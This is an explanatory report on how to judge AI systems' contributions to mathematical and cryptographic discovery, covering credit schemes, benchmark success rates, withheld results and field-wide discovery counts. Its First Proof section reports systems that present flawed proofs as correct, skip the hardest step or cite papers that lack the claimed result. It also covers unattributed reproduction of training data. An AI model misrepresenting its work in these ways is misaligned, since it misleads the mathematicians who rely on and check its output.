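They put an asterisk on grades they inferred and a dash where they could not tell. Their table has 24 entries, and in every one a person supplied the problem. Eleven entries have a dash for how the model found the solution, and nine for who checked the reasoning. Even authors who openly credit AI often leave out the facts readers need to judge its contribution.

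Grading the stages separately also shows which ones are weak. For example, Dimitris Papailiopoulos used AI agents to estimate how much information can get through a channel that randomly deletes bits. The project came with rigorous certificates for its computations, but Papailiopoulos admitted to not fully understanding the proof that connects those computations to the answer. Tian and Narayanan therefore infer a grade of A-0 and treat the result as provisional.

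They reject percentages as a way to divide credit. Someone might spend a month on routine calculations while a model supplies the one lemma that makes the proof possible, and the split depends on whether one counts hours, pages or ideas. A description of that lemma is also more useful than a percentage to anyone who wants to know what a model can do.

A benchmark still needs a simple rule. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* marks an open problem as solved by AI if the solution was primarily AI-generated, and removes the problem if people did most of the work. That works for scoring, but it doesn't distinguish a model that worked alone from one that did most of the work with an expert's guidance.

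Author lists can't replace these schemes because research groups disagree about what authorship means. Feng and colleagues believe that only people should write mathematics papers, since only people can take responsibility for errors and missing citations. OpenAI argues that claiming human authorship of an AI-generated proof would misrepresent how it was produced. Both positions are reasonable, but they mean that two papers with the same human contribution could list quite different authors.

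The people who fill in such forms also have reasons to misstate AI's role. Feng and colleagues note that AI companies benefit from exaggerating what their models did, and that mathematicians now have a similar incentive because mentioning AI brings a paper more attention. Tian and Narayanan suspect the opposite incentive when AI proposes the research question, since authors may not want to admit it.

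### Old answers, neglected problems and wrong questions

Feng and colleagues' experiment on the Erdős problems also shows how much the number of new results can shrink. Aletheia gave 63 technically correct answers, but 50 of them answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Eight of the other 13 already had solutions in the literature, which left five new results.

Even that number was hard to determine. The count of new solutions was once nine, but it fell as the team and outside experts searched the literature. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, which came out less than two weeks later, lists four and reclassifies problem 935 as a rediscovery. The team found searching the literature harder and slower than checking whether the proofs were correct.

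A model may also reproduce an argument from its training data without identifying the source, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism." They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs that it had copied the solutions it rediscovered. Such a search can reveal that a model looked up an answer during the run, but not that it learned the answer in training. Solutions that closely resemble known arguments are also common. Kevin Barreto, who helped obtain the GPT-5.2 solution to problem 728, stresses that it closely follows earlier human work.

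The team believes the newly solved problems were open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. The right expert could have solved any of them easily, and none of the solutions would make a research paper by itself. It is hard to measure how many people have tried a problem, because their failed attempts also usually go unpublished. Adamczewski looked for indirect evidence in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, the source of the benchmark's conjectures. For 47% of the conjectures, the entry for the underlying sequence lists no links or references. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of all the conjectures. A complete lack of citations is a good reason to discount a solution, although citations of a sequence don't show that anyone worked on a particular conjecture about it.

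OpenAI chose its August problems from those with no progress on the main question for at least a decade. This filter is weaker than it sounds, because it also admits problems that nobody worked on during that time.

Results on formal statements need a separate correction, because a formal statement may not match the intended question. *Formal Conjectures* separates three ways this can happen: somebody translates a clear problem incorrectly, the original leaves out details, or the original itself is wrong. Erdős problem 978 asks whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values with no large repeated factors of a certain kind. Attempts to formalize it showed that the question needed several extra conditions, including that a number $k$ in it not be a power of two. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers,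 but outside experts then explained that Erdős had misstated his intended question in the paper.

Adamczewski points out that faulty statements tend to be easier to prove or disprove. They therefore make up a larger share of the solved problems than of the whole set. A random sample of the whole set would underestimate how many solved problems are faulty, so each solved problem needs to be checked. *h1* (2026), which presents an automated theorem prover, is a good example. It lists eight proved targets from *Formal Conjectures* and marks two whose published statements were wrong and had to be changed before they were proved.

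The last correction is for spending. In Adamczewski's tests, each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures solved by roughly ten percentage points. A new model with ten times the budget of an old one could therefore look more capable only because of the extra spending. Comparisons should hold spending fixed or show the results at several budgets. High spending doesn't make a proof less valid, but it affects how soon a company could afford to do the same thing routinely.

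### Results that companies keep back

Companies also withhold successes, which biases the public record in the other direction. METR considers this plausible for discoveries about algorithms, and a better way to train models is worth more to a company if its competitors don't have it. Publishing a working attack on a widely used cipher too soon could do a lot of harm. So the most valuable and most dangerous discoveries are the most likely to be missing from the public record.

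In its July announcement, Anthropic said the attacks on HAWK and AES were the strongest it had found so far, which limits how much it could have withheld at the time. It also asked what researchers should do if a model broke a system in use. Since the US agencies' vague statement in December, readers can no longer assume that the strongest known attack is public.

Even the results that companies publish come out late. HAWK's designers knew about the attack at least four weeks before the public did. Google DeepMind finished its Erdős runs on 9 December 2025 and published at the end of January, by which time other people had solved some of the same problems. Such delays are reasonable, but a sign that becomes public two months after the event gives two months less warning than it seems to.

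Selective reporting and secrecy distort different things, so they don't cancel out, and a reader could easily be misled by both. Leaving out failures makes models look more reliable than they are. Withholding the best successes makes the most capable models look weaker than they are, or their abilities seem to arrive later than they did.

### HAWK and AES, stage by stage

Anthropic disclosed more about its July attacks than companies usually do. The table shows who did what and marks anything not public as unknown.

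| Stage | HAWK | AES reduced to 7 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Unknown who chose HAWK, or why | A researcher chose AES and insisted on 7 rounds |
| Building tools | Several copies of the model, with mathematical software and access to published papers | A researcher built a system for proposing and testing ideas, and the model rewrote it |
| Prompting | Advice on organizing the work; full text unknown | Anthropic published the main messages, which contain no cryptography |
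| Supplying ideas | The model found a hidden symmetry; people had already proved that one would help an attacker | The model found the main idea, within a family of attacks that people had developed |
| Checking | Researchers ran the attack, and HAWK's designers reviewed it | Two researchers spent nearly a month on it; extent of outside review unknown |
| Writing | Division of work unknown | Researchers prepared the paper; the model's share unknown |
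| Failures | Number of failed runs and other targets unknown | The first runs failed; number unknown |
| Cost | About $100,000; unknown whether this includes failures | About $100,000; unknown whether this includes failures |

The most important unknown about the HAWK result is why Anthropic chose that scheme. If Anthropic had its model attack all nine candidates left in the NIST contest and it broke one, that is a different result from choosing only HAWK and breaking it. Anthropic had begun to examine other schemes by July, but didn't say which ones had held up. Someone who knew the 2025 theorem about symmetries might also have chosen HAWK because it looked vulnerable, and readers couldn't learn that from the prompts. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, calls it concerning that the attack only extends existing tools, because AI is especially suited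 to such work.

The published messages show that the model supplied the cryptography in the AES result, but it is still unclear how to rate that result on the autonomy scale in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. An "essentially autonomous" result requires core content from AI and no essential human intervention, and here the model supplied the content only after the researcher talked it out of giving up. "Essentially autonomous" is probably still the better label, since Feng and colleagues give it to the arithmetic geometry paper, where a person told Aletheia which case to try next. But the label doesn't show that the model would have stopped without the researcher's encouragement.

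On Tian and Narayanan's scale, the reasoning behind the HAWK attack rates A-2 because HAWK's designers checked it independently. The AES attack rates at least A-1. Anthropic consulted academics about both attacks, but we don't know how much of the AES argument they checked, so a higher grade would be a guess.

### What a report must disclose

To count as strong evidence of what a model can do, a report should give:

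1. **Attempts:** every problem or target tried, with the outcome of each, including wrong answers that the system presented as correct. Where naming a target would be dangerous, a count is enough.
2. **Choice of problem:** who chose it, when and why, and how much work other people had already put into it.
3. **Setup:** the model, its tools and the full prompts.
4. **Ideas:** any that came from a person, and the closest earlier work.
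5. **Checking:** who checked the argument and the exact statement, how long it took, and whether the checkers had helped to produce the result.
6. **Cost:** total spending and human hours, including those that went into failures.
7. **Dates:** when the system found the result and when anyone outside the company first saw it.

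## Success rates on problem sets where failures are counted

In First Proof, a group of mathematicians tests AI systems on ten research problems at a time and discloses nearly everything on that list. The problems come from mathematicians who have solved them but not published the solutions, so no model can have read them. The group ran three rounds in 2026, and the differences between them show how much a success rate depends on who runs the test.

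### First Proof

The February round was informal. Anyone could spend a week running any system on the ten problems, each of which had a proof of at most five pages, and nobody formally graded the answers. The Harvard Mathematics Department says that all the systems together solved at least six problems, and that some answers were nearly impossible to vet. That count combines all participants' best answers after an unknown number of tries, so it isn't the success rate of any one system.

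*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter June round. Contributors promised not to work for AI companies during the project, and not to show their problems to any AI service that might keep the data. The organizers ran every system themselves. Each system had to use public models and got one attempt at each problem, with no further interaction and 24 hours for the whole set. One entrant was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work.

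Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without another review. First Proof accepts donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't use them to pay its editorial board.

Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's total as "six or seven". First Proof's later comparison between rounds implies seven for a harness called ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

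The First Proof organizers chose problems that were hard for AI in particular. Contributors first tested their candidate problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten that made the final set. Two other candidates were dropped because an AI system had found a result in the literature that nearly answered them. A typical research question would therefore probably be easier for these systems than a First Proof problem. However, every First Proof problem has a short solution, and a typical research question may not.

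How long a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, took its three contributors four to five weeks, but one system solved it with a different approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, which had taken Larry Guth about two weeks working a third of the usual hours.

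Similarity to published work seems to have mattered more. Problem 2 was a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently published after about four years of intermittent work. Before the test, Schwartz wrote that a correct solution unlike the published one would be wildly impressive, but that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could adapt it fairly quickly. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof.

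The wrong answers looked much like the right ones. Referees repeatedly found that a system had written out the routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest one, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. On problem 1, a harness from Princeton tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer. On problem 3, a harness from UCLA relied on a lemma that the referees refuted with a counterexample. A list of published successes doesn't show these errors because someone has already removed the bad proofs.

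#### The October round

For the October round, the organizers allowed proofs of up to 12 pages and gave negative marks for wrong answers, so that a system would score better by not answering than by guessing. According to First Proof (2026), at least one system solved each of the ten problems, apart from faults in citation and writing. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the individual scores, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the corresponding models.

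| System | Main model | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a single prompt | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean, an academic harness | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, Anthropic's entry | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, which anyone can download | 0 |

MerLean had access to GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than Astra did with one prompt. The software around a model can evidently lower its success rate as well as raise it, so the rate measures a particular setup rather than the model alone.

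Siege was the only system to make much use of the option to decline problems. It declined five and got three of the other five right, while Astra answered all ten and got seven right. Declining problems therefore didn't make Siege's answers more reliable than Astra's, at least in this very small sample.

Astra's score of seven out of ten was two higher than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's in June, but this is limited evidence of progress because the two rounds used different problems and Astra's score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The fall in cost is clearer. OpenAI's entry cost $117 in June and $36 in October, or about $23 and $5 per correct answer. ProofCouncil's cost per correct answer fell from about $455 to $210. These figures include the cost of failed attempts, unlike OpenAI's figure for its August results.

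### FrontierMath: Open Problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems tests whether AI can solve problems that nobody has solved, which First Proof can't do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built it and launched the full version in July 2026. (The original FrontierMath uses problems with known answers.) Epoch AI explains that results such as the one on unit distances had already proved that AI could make significant contributions, but that some mathematical results are more significant than others. An editorial board of mathematicians therefore helped sort the problems into tiers by importance.

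Each problem in Epoch AI's set has a verifier, a computer program that can check a proposed solution. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. Nobody had found one when Epoch AI chose the problem, but a computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly.

Requiring an answer that a program can check makes grading simple and hard to dispute, but it excludes most of mathematics. The Jacobian counterexample described earlier would suit such a test well, but the proof of local smoothing would not, because it establishes a general statement and doesn't produce an object that a program can inspect.

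Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem. At launch, each run allowed up to a million tokens of output and the use of Python, a command line and web search. A solution counts toward the headline score only after the verifier accepts it and a mathematician confirms it. Epoch AI also sells access to the verifiers, so a company could try one problem thousands of times in private and announce only the attempt that worked. That solution would be just as correct, but only Epoch AI's own runs give a success rate, because nobody else's number of attempts is public.

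Epoch AI (2026) also assembled a set of 68 Erdős problems to separate the more significant ones from the many that were open mainly through neglect. Thomas Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of that significance by August 2026, so very few of the roughly 100 Erdős problems that AI tools had helped close by February were that significant.

### AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaProof Nexus, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, attempted two sets of open questions written in Lean. It solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (8.9%). Neither Erdős nor the encyclopedia's contributors chose these questions to suit an AI system.

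Lean rejects every invalid proof, so the 344 Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus failed to solve took up Google DeepMind's computing time but almost none of mathematicians' time. People had to check only the problems it solved, to confirm that each formal statement meant what its author intended. Aletheia answers in ordinary language, and people had to read about 200 of its answers to find the few good ones.

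The same system did more than three times as well on the sequence conjectures as on the Erdős problems, so the success rate depends heavily on the list. It also depends on when the test is run and how much is spent. In Adamczewski's test, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of 492 conjectures (30%) from the same encyclopedia. The matching totals suggest that the two sets of conjectures are the same. If so, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate was more than three times the first system's, although some of the gain may have come from extra spending.

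### OpenAI's release of 6 October

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers from an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the papers form 372 groups of results, and this time OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the 372 results. OpenAI describes 63% of the problems as fully solved and says the model solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%. The table converts these shares into approximate counts and compares them with everything the model tried.

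| Outcome | Number | Share of the 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Solution of special cases only | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The headline rate of 9% falls to 6% when only full solutions are counted. Even 6% is remarkable for open problems across most areas of mathematics. The solved problems include 90 of the 500 that AI models listed as the most important open problems. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so the total does not come mainly from searching for exceptions.

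By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. These 17 proofs make up 4.6% of the results and reflect only the errors found in the first four days. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the Lean files matched the original problems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes mathematicians who advise OpenAI as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion". That seems fair, since more than half of the results had no complete Lean proof.

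Some results also depend on others in the same release. One paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results that nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed by 10 October. Four papers cite a new theorem about the zeros of the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. An error in one paper could therefore invalidate several results, so the 372 results are not all independent successes. The zeta theorem, at least, has strong independent support from November's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. The theorem rules out zeros in part of the region where the hypothesis does, so that proof implies the theorem for the zeta function.

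#### Human help and cost

OpenAI said that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). It published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten proofs. For the other 362 results, readers have only the company's statement about how little people helped.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as an average result, the price of a full solution would be between

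$$\frac{4000 \times \$100}{234} \approx \$1{,}700 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4000 \times \$1{,}000}{234} \approx \$17{,}000.$$

The true figure could be higher, because failures usually cost more than successes. It would still be small compared with a mathematician's salary for the months such a problem might take. However, the three-hour average is a poor guide to the best results. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the zeta theorem, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that the theorem needed far more computing.

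#### Why the rate fell from 45% to 9%

OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, which would have produced 1,800 results from 4,000 problems instead of 372. A worse model is unlikely to explain this nearly fivefold difference. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, describes a model that the company had begun training on 28 August and that had already settled more than 100 long-standing problems. The October release appears to come from the same model. If so, the difference must have another cause, such as the choice of problems, the effort spent on each one or the definition of success.

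A company's own problem list is weaker evidence than one set by outsiders, mainly because the company chooses the problems and decides how to count the results. It can pick problems in areas where it knows its model is strong. After seeing the results, it can decide whether two related questions count as one problem and whether solving a special case counts as a success. It can also quietly drop a badly worded problem that the model failed, while keeping one that the model solved. None of this requires dishonesty, since each decision may look sensible on its own. Outsiders also can't repeat the test while the model remains unreleased.

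First Proof removes most of these choices by fixing the problems and grading rules before any system sees them. OpenAI's total still deserves some trust, because a company that wanted only to impress people would have had little reason to follow a rate of 45% with one of 9%. The release also shows that a model can solve hundreds of problems that no one knew beforehand were within reach, which First Proof can't show.

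Outsiders' problem lists can be unrepresentative too. First Proof screens out problems that public models can already solve, and Epoch AI needs problems that a program can check. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) samples conjectures at random from recent mathematical papers. Its success rate therefore applies to the whole collection sampled, although most of those conjectures have had far less attention than the problems mathematicians consider important.

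### CryptanalysisBench

CryptanalysisBench applies the same kind of counting to code-breaking. Anthropic built it with researchers from ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and the University of Haifa, according to 0dev's *Anthropic and Academic Partners Introduce CryptanalysisBench to Evaluate LLMs*, so an AI company helped choose the tasks on which its own models competed. The range of choices was fairly narrow, though, because most of the 191 tasks come from four public NIST contests, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier (2026), *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*. A program can check practical attacks automatically, which leaves little room for generous grading.

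The tasks fall into three tiers, the first of which contains schemes that people already know how to break in practice. The security company Aviatrix reports that the five models tested, four from Anthropic and OpenAI and one called GLM-5.2, broke between 65% and 86% of these. Published attacks on such schemes may well be in the training data, so a model may succeed partly by remembering an attack and turning its description into working code. The failures are more informative, and even the best model failed on about one in seven of these schemes.

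In the second tier, each model broke between 6 and 12 schemes at full strength. Most full-strength breaks relied on faulty code or loose specifications, and finding those is closer to searching software for flaws than to discovering new mathematics.

Aviatrix names two findings as new: the key-recovery attack on SpoC and an error in a security proof for KINDI, a lattice-based encryption scheme. The proof was supposed to show that KINDI stays secure even if an attacker can have chosen messages decrypted. An error in a proof doesn't by itself give anyone a way to break the scheme, so the SpoC attack is the stronger result. Either finding would have made a good announcement on its own, but the benchmark also shows readers that they came from 191 tasks and five models.

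### The sets side by side

| Set | Who chose the problems | Did anyone have an answer? | Who checked | Human help during the test | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February | Research mathematicians | Yes | Informal online discussion | Unverified | At least 6 of 10, all systems combined |
| First Proof, June | Research mathematicians | Yes | 2 or 3 specialists per answer | None | 7 of 10 combined; best system 6 or 7 |
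| First Proof, October | Research mathematicians | Yes | 2 or 3 specialists per answer | None | 10 of 10 combined; best system 9 |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Epoch AI and mathematicians | No | A program, then a mathematician | None in Epoch AI's own runs | Running count of confirmed solutions |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | Paul Erdős | No known answer | Lean | Not stated | 9 of 353 (2.5%) |
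| AlphaProof Nexus, number sequences | Contributors to the encyclopedia | No known answer | Lean | Not stated | 44 of 492 (8.9%) |
| OpenAI, 6 October | OpenAI | No known answer | Lean for 42% of results; otherwise incomplete | Mostly one prompt, by OpenAI's account | 372 of about 4,000 (9.3%); 5.9% in full |
| CryptanalysisBench, first tier | Anthropic and academics | Yes, published attacks | Mostly a program | Not stated | 65% to 86%, depending on the model |
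| CryptanalysisBench, second tier | Anthropic and academics | Some attacks were new | Mostly a program | Not stated | 6 to 12 schemes, depending on the model |

The best systems solve most problems when somebody already has an answer. Success rates on open problems are lower. They are below 10% on all three large sets in the table, and Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of the sequence conjectures in Adamczewski's test. The sets differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure how much a known answer helps. But the gap does make a score of nine out of ten on First Proof a poor predictor of how often a system will succeed on an open question.

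The practical value of a success rate also depends on how easily failures can be detected. At OpenAI's October rate, a user would have to pose about 17 problems to get one full solution. The other 16 are a minor problem if Lean rejects them, but if each is a polished proof with an error at its hardest step, specialists could need more time to check the proofs than the system saves.

Most of these rates don't show whether a failure was bad luck. A system that scores 70% might have a 70% chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve the same 70% of the problems and never the rest. Repeated runs would soon solve the whole set in the first case but wouldn't help in the second. First Proof gives each system only one attempt per problem, so its results can't distinguish between these cases. Epoch AI's four runs per problem can begin to distinguish between them if readers see the result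 of each run as well as the total.

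## Rates of discovery across whole fields

Every success rate depends on the choice of problems. Counting everything a field discovers in a year avoids that choice and reduces the effect of selective announcements. A company can publish its ten best results and omit its failures, but it has little control over how many flaws curl's maintainers confirm from all sources. The count also includes what people find without AI, so if AI systems mostly found things that people were about to find anyway, announcements would increase while the total barely changed.

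Totals have problems of their own. The number of discoveries that become public in a year is roughly

$$D = E \times p \times s,$$

where $E$ is the effort that goes into searching, $p$ is the number of discoveries per unit of effort, and $s$ is the share that the finders disclose. Someone who wants to know whether AI has become better at discovery cares mostly about $p$, but usually only $D$ is visible. If $D$ grows elevenfold while effort quadruples and disclosure stays the same, $p$ has grown only 2.75 times. And nobody can say how much $D$ has grown without comparable records from before AI had much effect.

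In their August 2026 survey for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted every such series they could find. They looked for changes in slope and picked January 2026 as the point when AI's effects might first show. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain despite its checks.

### Software flaws

Disclosures of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) accelerated most sharply. The table gives METR's counts for four sources. The annual pace assumes that the rest of 2026 continues at the same rate.

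| Source | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Annual pace compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws with an AI credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 46% confirmed, another 23% possible |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The figures for curl and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, start from single digits, so a few reports could change the ratios a lot. The ratios for Firefox and Microsoft are steadier. Two general databases also show a rise. By early August, the US National Vulnerability Database had recorded as many flaws as in all of 2025, and Google's database of open-source flaws had recorded considerably more.

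Flaws credited to AI account for only part of the increase. Without them, curl would still have disclosed 21 in less than six months, more than twice its total for 2025. Microsoft credited AI with finding just 26 flaws, yet in July it told customers to expect more security updates "as AI helps defenders discover more issues". So AI probably helped find some of the uncredited flaws. People may have found others because they were searching harder, fearing that attackers with AI would find them first.

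Curl gave its lowest severity rating to seven of its nine flaws in 2025 and 22 of its 36 in 2026, so the number rated above that rose from two to 14. But 11 of those 14 aren't credited to AI. In the sources that rate severity, METR found that the more severe categories also grew, though generally more slowly.

Flaws that attackers are known to have used increased much less. METR quotes the security company VulnCheck, which found 10% more of them in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while disclosed flaws rose by 45%. The ratio of exploited to disclosed flaws therefore fell by about a quarter:

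$$\frac{1.10}{1.45} \approx 0.76.$$

The slow growth in known exploitation is only weak evidence against a real rise in discovery, though it may mean that the new flaws are less useful to attackers. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, and the count depends heavily on how fast defenders work, because a flaw fixed in time never enters it. In *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They’re just not evenly distributed*, Saxe (2026) tracks a particularly dangerous kind of flaw that lets a stranger break into an internet-facing business system with no login and no click. These rose from about 126 a quarter in 2025 to 617 in July through September 2026. Saxe finds that Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple have nonetheless prevented mass exploitation, while some other flaws have fed a "frenzy" of crime and espionage.

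### Mathematics in August

In mathematics, METR used lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up in advance. Nobody can add easy problems to such a list afterwards, but most of the lists are short. The last dated solution to a problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list is from 1998. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 questions in computational geometry, had 17 solutions, 13 of them from 2010 or earlier and none credited to AI.

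Progress on Ben Green's list of 100 problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, showed a hint of acceleration. Mathematicians solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In the eight months after Green revised the list in December 2025, three more solutions or partial solutions appeared, two of them with AI. If solutions appeared at random at the old rate, an eight-month period would have three or more about 13% of the time, so this could easily be luck. Counting the Jacobian conjecture, from Smale's 1998 list, AI had helped with three problems across all the lists. METR called this "some evidence of acceleration", but weak evidence.

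The much longer Erdős list has unreliable dates. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper cited on Bloom's website, although Bloom warns that the site doesn't record when problems were solved. The count rises in 2026, along with a burst of solutions credited to AI. But it also rises in 2024, and METR has no good explanation for that rise, so another unexplained rise could happen.

### The most-discussed problems by December

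On 2 December, Binder (2026) published a longer list with better dates in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. With some help from Claude Fable, Binder used zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature, to rank open problems by how often papers mention them in titles and abstracts. Of the top 100 problems, 32 had been settled in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a full year was four, in 1984 and 2008.

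Some kind of ranking is necessary because AI can now settle minor questions in bulk. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) reports that on one website, Left to Solve, volunteers and their AI agents solved two thousand smaller problems within a few weeks. Binder's table separates the problems by rank:

| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Yearly rate per problem | Solved since May 2026 | Yearly rate per problem | Speed-up |
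|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% | 47 times |

The historical column adds up to 177 solutions, or about 3.5 a year. At that pace, the 95 solutions since May would have taken about 27 years. According to Binder's post, as quoted by Techno | Phil | oSoph, AI systems or people working with them solved 88 of the 95, and people working without AI solved the other seven.

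Binder also tested an idea Tim Gowers discussed in August, that language models are especially good at finding counterexamples. Explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the problems that people solved over the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds made up about a third of each group, so by this measure the AI and human results look similar.

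#### How far the count can be trusted

Mentions measure attention better than difficulty. Researchers may mention a problem often because it is famous, or because they assume its answer to prove something else. Rank in the table seems to be a poor guide to difficulty, since people solved about 1% a year of both the top ten problems and those ranked near 300th. A search like this may also miss hard questions that have no standard name.

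A ranking by importance also shows a large effect, though. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compare problems in pairs on criteria such as how central each one is to its field. ProofAtlas says the ranking isn't an expert consensus, and AI models may share blind spots about which problems matter. Still, the 90 important problems that Leech and colleagues noted among OpenAI's October results come from this list, so a single release covered 18% of it.

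Some solutions aren't independent. The proof of local smoothing also settled the restriction and Kakeya conjectures, so a list that names all three would count one breakthrough three times. The starting date also inflates the rate, because OpenAI's unit distance result came in May. Starting in January would lower the rate by somewhat less than half, even if AI had solved nothing on the list before May. Neither problem comes close to explaining a speed-up of about 50 times. A few faulty proofs wouldn't explain it either, since 28 of the 32 solutions in the top 100 would have to be wrong to bring the count down to the previous record for a full year.

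The historical baseline may be too low. Seven solutions credited to people alone in about half a year is nearly four times the old pace. That could be luck, or some mathematicians may have used AI without saying so, or the data may be missing older solutions. If older solutions are missing, the table could overstate the speed-up by up to a factor of four. But AI-assisted solutions still outnumber unassisted ones by more than 12 to 1 over the same months, and that comparison doesn't depend on historical data.

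An earlier estimate also suggests that the baseline isn't wildly wrong. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, collected in 2014 and updated in 2020. It found that a notable conjecture has a half-life of about 100 years, meaning an even chance of a solution within a century. That corresponds to a yearly rate of

$$\frac{\ln 2}{100} \approx 0.7\%,$$

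a little over half of Binder's figure. AI Impacts warns of biases too, since its sample contains only conjectures that people still remember. Even so, a list of 300 problems at that rate would produce about one solution in six months, not 95.

Projecting the rate forward would be a mistake, because the open problems had accumulated over decades and a new method can quickly solve those that suit it. Once those are solved, the rate could fall even if AI keeps improving. Counts of newly found software flaws could fall for the same reason, since old software also contains a backlog of undiscovered flaws.

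### What changed in four months

Part of the contrast between "weak" evidence in August and an unprecedented rise in December arises because METR and Binder used different lists. Smale's list allows a fairer comparison. When METR published, mathematicians had resolved five of Smale's 18 problems in 28 years, one of them with AI. By late November, less than four months later, AI had helped settle three more: Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis and the search for a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of solved Millennium Problems rose from one to three over the same period.

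Field-wide counts therefore give warning slowly. OpenAI announced the unit distance result in May, but the change in the total for the most-discussed problems became unmistakable only about half a year later. METR's cautious reading in August was reasonable given its data, but anyone who waited for a clear break in those short lists would have learned about the change well after mathematicians did.

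### What preprints add

Papers are far more numerous than solved problems, and new ones appear every day. Combinatorics papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post work before formal review, averaged 368 a month in 2025. METR counted 377 in January 2026 and 743 in July. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) describes similar but less dramatic growth in other areas and says it is unclear how much of the extra work is interesting or correct.

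Litt also describes three groups that found very similar proofs of Feige's conjecture, a statement about sums of random quantities, at almost the same time. Two of the groups disclosed that AI had found the result. A count of papers would count this single advance three times.

*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026, for Epoch AI) reports that the share of preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. Authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution in only 6% of the preprints, so most of the acknowledgments must be for lesser help, which could include editing or checking.

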